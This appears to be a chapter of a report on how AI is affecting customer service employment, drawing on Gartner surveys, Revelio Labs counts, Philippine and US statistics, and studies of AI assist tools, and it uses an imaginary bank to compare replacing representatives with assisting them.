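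Uber cut 10% of its customer service jobs on 22 July 2026. The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026), also from Bloomberg, says this was the first time Uber had linked layoffs to AI. Uber doesn't publish the size of its customer service operation, so outsiders can't tell how many people lost their jobs.

Megha Yethadka, who runs the operation, wrote in an internal memo that it had become too complex and needed reorganising before it could make full use of AI: "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes." By her account, Uber cut the jobs to prepare for AI, not because AI had already taken over the work. Uber also told remote employees in the operation to move near an office, and some may leave for that reason. Six weeks later, Uber announced that it would cut 10% of its workforce, mainly by removing layers of management. According to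 Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026), the company did not mention AI as a reason that time.

### Gartner's staffing surveys

Gartner asked customer service leaders about staffing in two recent surveys. It published results from the first in December 2025 and April 2026. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports the second. The questions were not identical, so only the first row of percentages can be compared directly.

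| | September–October 2025 | July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders surveyed | 321 | 275 |
| Have cut representatives because of AI | 20% | 21% |
| Layoffs | 31% have made or plan them by early 2027 | 20% use forced reductions |
| Not replacing leavers | 63% shrink this way | 45% have frozen hiring |
| Moving representatives to other service roles | 75% | 71% |
| Hiring specialists to support AI | 42% | More than half |

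The change from 20% to 21% could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The organisations that had cut staff did so by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If all the organisations were about the same size and the others had cut nobody, that would be about 3.5% of all representatives (21% × 16.7%), which is small in a trade where 30% leave every year.

Leaders expected much larger changes. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reports that 91% of leaders in the 2025 survey were under pressure from executives to introduce AI, and over 80% expected to reduce the number of representatives. Some of those cuts may still come, since a hiring freeze takes time to shrink a team. But 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers, which also reduces staff per contact without job losses.

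Disappointing returns are another reason for the slow pace. In the 2026 survey, only 4% of leaders said that AI had brought the return they expected (Gibson, 2026, *AI ROI falls short for customer service*). The others may still have made money, because a profitable project can fall short of an ambitious forecast.

These are leaders' own answers, and a leader may prefer to attribute a cut to AI rather than to falling sales. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, said in February 2026 that broader economic conditions had influenced most of the recent staff cuts. Gartner also makes money by advising the kinds of companies it surveys, and it can sell more advice on redesigning a workforce if companies think the task is complicated.

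### Forecasts of rehiring

Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. In the survey that Gibson reports, 7% of leaders said they had rehired after earlier cuts and 11% planned to within 18 months. Gartner considers this early support for its forecast.

The numbers are compatible with the forecast but don't confirm it. The 7% and 11% are shares of all 275 leaders, not just of the 21% who had cut staff because of AI. If every organisation that had rehired or planned to were among that 21%, then a third of the 21% had already rehired (7/21), and the share would reach 86% if the rest carried out their plans (18/21). But Gibson's figures refer to rehiring after "previous reductions", some of which may have had nothing to do with AI, so the true share could be much lower.

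Gartner's forecast would also count a company that cut 100 people and rehired one. Job titles make the forecast harder still to check, because someone hired as an "AI support specialist" could be doing an old job or a new one. A later forecast covers all occupations and counts people instead of companies. Gartner (2026) predicted in October that organisations would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI by 2029, often at a higher cost, unless they changed how they plan their workforces. If it is right, 70% of the replaced workers would not get their jobs back, so many companies could rehire while the number of jobs still fell sharply.

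### Assist tools

A company can also use AI to make its representatives faster. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which studied 5,179 representatives at a large software company. In late 2020, the company began introducing a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. During each chat, the tool suggested replies and relevant documents, which the representative could use or ignore.

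The company gave people the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. Representatives with the tool solved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers solved 34% more, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Representatives with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. In a later version of the study, published in 2025, the average gain was 15%, and quality fell slightly among the best representatives.

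The tool had learned from the company's own chats, including those of its most successful representatives. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it passed their habits on to newcomers, which would explain why experts gained so little. A company that lets its experts go would therefore have fewer good chats for such a tool to learn from.

Later experiments assigned tools at random and found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Alibaba with a tool that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Chats became shorter and customers rated them higher, but customers came back with the same problem about as often. The weakest representatives gained most, and the quality of the strongest representatives' work declined. In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied about 250,000 chats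 at a meal delivery company. Representatives with AI suggestions replied about 22% faster, customers' messages became more positive, and the least experienced representatives again gained most.

All three studies tested models that are now old. A current tool might help experts too, since it could search a bank's 698 documents faster than they can. But a model good enough to help an expert with disputes is also closer to handling them alone, so better models strengthen the case for both helping experts and working without them.

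### Replacement or assistance at the bank

The imaginary bank's AI agent saves $25,000 a month. If an assist tool let all 100 representatives handle 15% more contacts an hour, it would save 1,957 hours a month, worth about $78,000. Licences at Fin's price of $35 a person would cost $3,500.

| | Monthly saving |
|---|---|
| AI agent tries every contact | $25,000 |
| Assist tool for all representatives | $75,000 |
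| Both | $78,000 |
| Agent takes only easy contacts, with no assist tool | $90,000 |
| Agent takes only easy contacts, and representatives have the assist tool | $140,000 |

With the assist tool in place, an agent that tries every contact saves the bank only about $3,000 more a month. It takes over easy contacts that the tool has already made cheaper, and the bank still pays for the agent's failed attempts at hard ones. An agent that received only the contacts it could finish would save $65,000 more. Recognising hard contacts early therefore matters more to the bank than choosing between an agent and an assist tool.

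The result depends heavily on the 15% gain. The bank's representatives may gain less if they are more experienced than those in the software company, and connecting the tool to the bank's systems costs extra on top of the licence fee. With a 5% gain, the tool would save about $25,000, the same as the agent. If upkeep cost another $20,000 a month, the tool would need a gain of about 9% to save as much.

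People who favour replacement can point out that an assist tool only shortens the six minutes staff spend on an easy contact, while an AI agent saves all six. The AI agent can also answer hundreds of customers at once when something goes wrong. Models are improving quickly, so a bank that builds its staffing around today's models may soon be paying for more people than it needs.

Assisting representatives with AI has the greatest advantage over using an agent alone when mistakes are expensive. The bank would lose $35 on every disputed payment it handed to the agent, while a representative with a good tool can correct a wrong suggestion before it reaches the customer. High turnover also makes the tool more valuable, because the team always has many novices, who gain most from it. The representatives also remain available when the agent fails. However, busy representatives sometimes accept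 bad suggestions.

The bank can reduce the team gradually through turnover, so it doesn't have to settle the argument first. It can stop replacing people who leave, count the hours that representatives work on contacts each month, and compare the total with the forecast of 11,413. Representatives who move to other departments, as they do at 39% of the organisations in Gartner's 2026 survey, could return for a few hours during an outage if the bank keeps their training up to date.

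The bank also has to start hiring again before the team shrinks to its target size. About six people would leave during the three months it takes to train a recruit, so a bank aiming for 76 representatives should begin recruiting when it still has 82.

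## What is happening to customer service jobs

The world's call centres employ fewer people than they did in 2023, after more than a decade of growth. The Philippines, the largest centre of outsourced phone work, is still adding jobs. Economists disagree about how much of the decline elsewhere is due to AI.

### The worldwide count

Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The company compared each of 70 quarter-end counts since 2009 with the count a year earlier. Only the latest eight were lower, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

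Revelio's counts come largely from online professional profiles, so they depend on who has a profile and how promptly people update it. Call centre workers in poorer countries are probably less likely to have one than office workers in rich countries.

Revelio also compared employment in call centres with employment in other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Call centre employment has since stalled or fallen, while other office work has kept growing. This is stronger evidence about AI than the 5.3% figure, because a general slump would have reduced growth in both.

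### Growth in the Philippines

Philippine contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figures come from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, which represents the industry.

Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said Philippine call centre employment had nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. That total seems to be the association's figure for the whole outsourcing industry, about 1.9 million, which includes IT work.

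Several differences help to reconcile growth in the Philippines with a worldwide decline.

The analyst firm Cavell estimates that there were 15.3 million contact centre representatives worldwide in 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). A 5.3% fall in that total is roughly 800,000 jobs. Two and a half years of Philippine growth at the 2025 rate would add only 150,000 jobs.

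The Philippine count stops at the end of 2025, while Revelio's continues into 2026, when the decline was steepest. The association still expects the whole industry to grow by about 3% in 2026.

The association's contact centre segment also covers other outsourced business processes. If an outsourcer moved 1,000 people from phones to processing insurance claims, the association's total would stay the same even though there would be 1,000 fewer call centre workers.

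These differences don't fully resolve the conflict. Revelio found that call centre employment had stalled or fallen in middle-income countries as a group, so either the Philippines is an exception or the two counts measure different workers.

The evidence for India is weaker. Slok points out that between 2021 and July 2026 unemployment fell from around 7% to 6% in India and from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and outsourcing is a small part of both economies. The Philippines has a labour force of around 50 million, so losing 100,000 call centre jobs would raise its unemployment rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

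Slok explains the growth with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. If AI makes each contact cheaper, he argues, companies will want more contacts. That saves jobs only if contacts grow fast enough. At the imaginary bank, where the AI agent could take over a third of the working hours, contacts of every kind would have to rise by half to keep all 100 representatives busy.

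The Philippine outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 workforce target from 2.5 million, set in 2022, to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The lower figure would mean fewer jobs than today. Jack Madrid, the industry association's president, blamed AI, changes in what clients buy and competition from other countries. Punongbayan calculates that the old target needed growth of about 9.6% a year, far above the 3.7% achieved in 2025, so the cut partly corrects an unrealistic plan.

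### The United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025, about 7% fewer than the 2,859,000 that Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, gives for 2023. Some of the drop may come from changes in measurement, because the bureau counts jobs in more than one way.

The bureau expects customer service jobs to fall by a further 141,800, or 5%, by 2035, while employment in all occupations grows by 3%. Its figures show a larger loss in the last two years alone. Its previous projection, reported by Contact Center Pipeline (2025), was a fall from 2.8 million jobs in 2024 to 2.7 million in 2034, but the number had already dropped to that level by 2025.

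The bank Goldman Sachs published a much larger figure in August 2026. The bank found call centre employment 39% below trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*. If the earlier trend pointed to 300,000 jobs and there are now 183,000, the gap is 39%. Some of those missing jobs never existed, so the figure does not mean that 39% of workers lost their jobs. It also depends on which years the researchers used to draw the trend.

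Goldman Sachs seems to have measured the call centre industry, which leaves out most customer service representatives. Only 8% of them work in business support services, the category that includes outsourced call centres. The rest work directly for retailers, insurers and other companies. The industry can therefore shrink much faster than the occupation, especially if its clients move work abroad.

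Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that US customer service job postings are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while total job postings are above theirs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of AI and young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by three Stanford economists. It was first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

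Researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or do, and split them into five groups. Customer service is the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other three groups. That gap was 15% in July 2025.

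Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people did not leave or lose those jobs more often than before.

Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and held up where they mainly use it for help with their own work. Customer service representatives are among the occupations with the most use of AI to do tasks for people. The study does not separately measure the effect on these workers, though ADP's summary of the 2025 version (ADP Research) named customer support and software development as examples of occupations where employment declined.

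Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared (Fortune, 2026). Some attributed the pattern to higher interest rates, which started rising in March 2022. Other researchers found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, or that the link with AI was much weaker after accounting for remote work.

The revision tests these objections by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

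| Test, for workers aged 22 to 25 | Gap between most and least exposed |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −17.9 points |
| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Adjusted for remote work | −15.2 |
| Adjusted for the share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. Schooling lost during the pandemic may have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Alternatively, AI may be best at knowledge that people learn from books, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

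Customer service usually requires only a high school diploma, so the most relevant result is for occupations with few college graduates. Among these, the occupations most exposed to AI also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. Worse education among college graduates can't easily explain this.

The pandemic is a harder problem. Exposed jobs did unusually well in 2020, so some decline was likely. The gap rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to its peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came later.

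Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement* that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring became less stable after they improved the data. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

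Other studies have mixed results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) lists one that found employment growing in sectors more exposed to AI, and another, using government records, that found less hiring of young workers, though the trends may predate ChatGPT. Punongbayan cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States. Customer service employs a small share of the workforce, so this finding doesn't rule out job losses there.

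### Telling AI apart from other causes

AI spread at the same time as three other changes that could also have cut customer service jobs. Each would leave a different pattern.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Call centres fall behind other office work, and young people find fewer openings | Revelio finds the first, Brynjolfsson and colleagues the second for exposed jobs in general |
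| Offshoring | Jobs fall in rich countries and rise by a similar number elsewhere | The Philippines gained jobs, but the world total fell |
| End of the pandemic surge | Jobs fall back to their earlier path, then stop falling | US postings are below their pre-pandemic level, and Revelio's decline is getting steeper |
| Weak demand | Most kinds of work decline together | Other office work is still growing in middle-income countries |

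Revelio's worldwide total is the best check on offshoring, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila leaves the total unchanged. Its comparison with other office work also makes weak demand an unlikely explanation in middle-income countries. But Revelio dates the split from ChatGPT's release, and chatbots built without language models were already handling simple contacts. Companies could also have improved their websites and apps, which would have the same effect on these figures.

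Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested more alternative explanations than anyone else, but only for exposed occupations as a group. To check whether offshoring explained their results, they looked at jobs that people can't do from home and found a similar gap. That is weak evidence about call centre work, which companies have been moving abroad since the 1990s.

Goldman Sachs found that job openings had grown more slowly since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI. Of these three measures, its gap from trend is the worst at separating causes, because it includes everything that pushed employment off its earlier path. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *华尔街投行巨头揭露AI正悄悄吃掉这些岗位* (2026), the bank also analysed more than 800 occupations. It found that where exposure to AI was ten points higher, hiring growth was about 0.1 points a year lower across the US workforce and more than 0.2 points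 lower for entry-level workers. These effects are far too small to explain a 39% gap.

A better test would compare companies that introduced AI agents with similar companies that did not. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so the Stanford economists compared US states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that used AI most, and fell least in the states that used it least. But states with heavy AI use may also have more technology companies, which cut hiring for other reasons. Comparing companies would have a similar weakness, since a company already planning to shrink may be quicker to buy an AI agent.

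The number of layoffs that companies blame on AI doesn't show how many customer service jobs it has replaced. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs across all US occupations from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). October accounted for only about 1,200 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The count misses jobs that companies left empty when somebody quit. Most of the customer service leaders in Gartner's surveys said they were shrinking their teams this way. The count may also include jobs that companies would have cut anyway.

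There is enough evidence to conclude that AI has reduced hiring in call centres. The decline has continued after the other explanations stopped applying, and it is concentrated where software can do the work. No study has yet shown how many jobs this amounts to.

### Work for those who stay

Customer service representatives already face pressure to answer a set number of calls while supervisors monitor them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI can make this worse by leaving them with the difficult cases and by letting a company check every conversation instead of a sample.

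At the imaginary bank, a representative can currently handle between six and seven contacts an hour. If the AI agent takes the easy ones, a representative can handle at most five. If a manager kept the old target, representatives would be unable to meet it and would appear to have become slower.

Pay has not risen to match the harder work. Forrester reports that customer service salary growth has stagnated since May 2025. Representatives' median hourly pay in the United States is 12% below the median for all occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that AI has raised base pay in occupations exposed to it, although some economists expect pay to rise when technology removes a job's simplest tasks, because the remaining work needs more skill. Employers can hold pay down more easily when there are fewer openings elsewhere.

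Bruce von Maltitz, whose company 1Stream sells call centre technology, argues that AI could reduce staff turnover and the strain on workers' mental health in South African call centres, where turnover is high and many recruits are young people in their first job (Von Maltitz (2026), in *AI could reduce call centre job churn*). An assist tool that finds the answer during an angry call may well make the job easier, but an AI agent that takes only the calm customers would make it harder by leaving staff with the angry ones.

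### The way into office work

In poorer countries, call centres have offered formal office jobs to people without experience. According to a working paper from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, cited by Revelio, the jobs most exposed to automation make up a small share of employment in lower-income countries. But they are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs through which women and young people have found lasting, decent work. Losing these jobs could therefore do a lot of harm to these groups even if it barely changed a country's employment rate.

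Revelio tracked call centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. So the growth of better-paid office work has done little to help most people leaving call centres.

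Employers will also need another way to train beginners if AI takes the simple enquiries they learn from. Punongbayan suggests paid apprenticeships and supervised steps towards harder work, and judging training programmes by whether people get jobs, keep them and earn more. He adds that the Philippines should train people for specialised services such as healthcare administration and financial analysis. These jobs need more knowledge than answering questions about account balances, so the people who do that work would not automatically get them.

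### Forecasts

Forecasts for the next few years range from rapid collapse to steady growth. Converting them to yearly rates makes them easier to compare.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Yearly change | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Half of call centre workers could lose their jobs by 2030 | About −16% | Sells advice on customer service and AI |
| WDGC, a site-selection consultancy | US decline nearer 10% than the official figure | About −1% | Advises on where to locate call centres |
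| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 5% fewer US representatives by 2035 | −0.5% | None obvious |
| Philippine industry association | 1.85 to 2.14 million workers in 2028 | −0.9% to +4.0% | Represents outsourcers |
| Cavell | 16.8 million representatives worldwide in 2029 | +2.4% | Sells market research |

Forrester's forecast reached a wide audience through a Bloomberg article in July 2026, summarised in Lenta.ru's *Половине сотрудников кол-центров предрекли потерю работы из-за ИИ* (2026). According to the article, the sharpest losses would be in countries such as the Philippines, where Western companies have sent the work that is easiest to automate. Revelio has measured a fall in employment of roughly 2% a year since the 2023 peak. To halve in four years, employment would have to fall about eight times as fast. AI agents would also have to take over difficult contacts, and the best ones still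 failed about half of the tasks in the newest τ-Banking results. Laws that give customers a right to speak to a person would slow the change further.

Even a 16% yearly fall in jobs would not require mass layoffs, because a company with 30% annual turnover could achieve it by replacing just under half of those who leave. The job losses in such a forecast may therefore come mostly from reduced hiring.

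Cavell's optimistic forecast predicts job growth from 2025, but Revelio's count was already falling by then. Cavell also estimates that companies will create 1.9 million fewer jobs by 2029 than they would without automation, so it expects growing demand to outweigh a large effect from AI.

The official US projection probably understates the decline in customer service jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts with the labour force and the whole economy, works out employment in each industry, and then divides it among occupations. This method suits slow changes better than a technology whose abilities improve within months. The projected decline of 0.5% a year is also well below the recent rate.

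In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which sells the models that would do the work, gave customer support as the clearest example of jobs that would be "totally, totally gone" because of AI. By May 2026, according to Sellers, he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast AI would displace jobs.

Goldman Sachs, by contrast, has raised its forecast. Its earlier base case was that AI would displace 6% to 7% of all workers over about ten years. In October 2026 its economist Joseph Briggs raised this to about one in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs also found that companies have usually held off on automation layoffs until economic downturns. If they do so again, customer service jobs could decline slowly for several years and then fall sharply in a recession, when it will be hardest to tell the effect of AI from that of weak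 demand.
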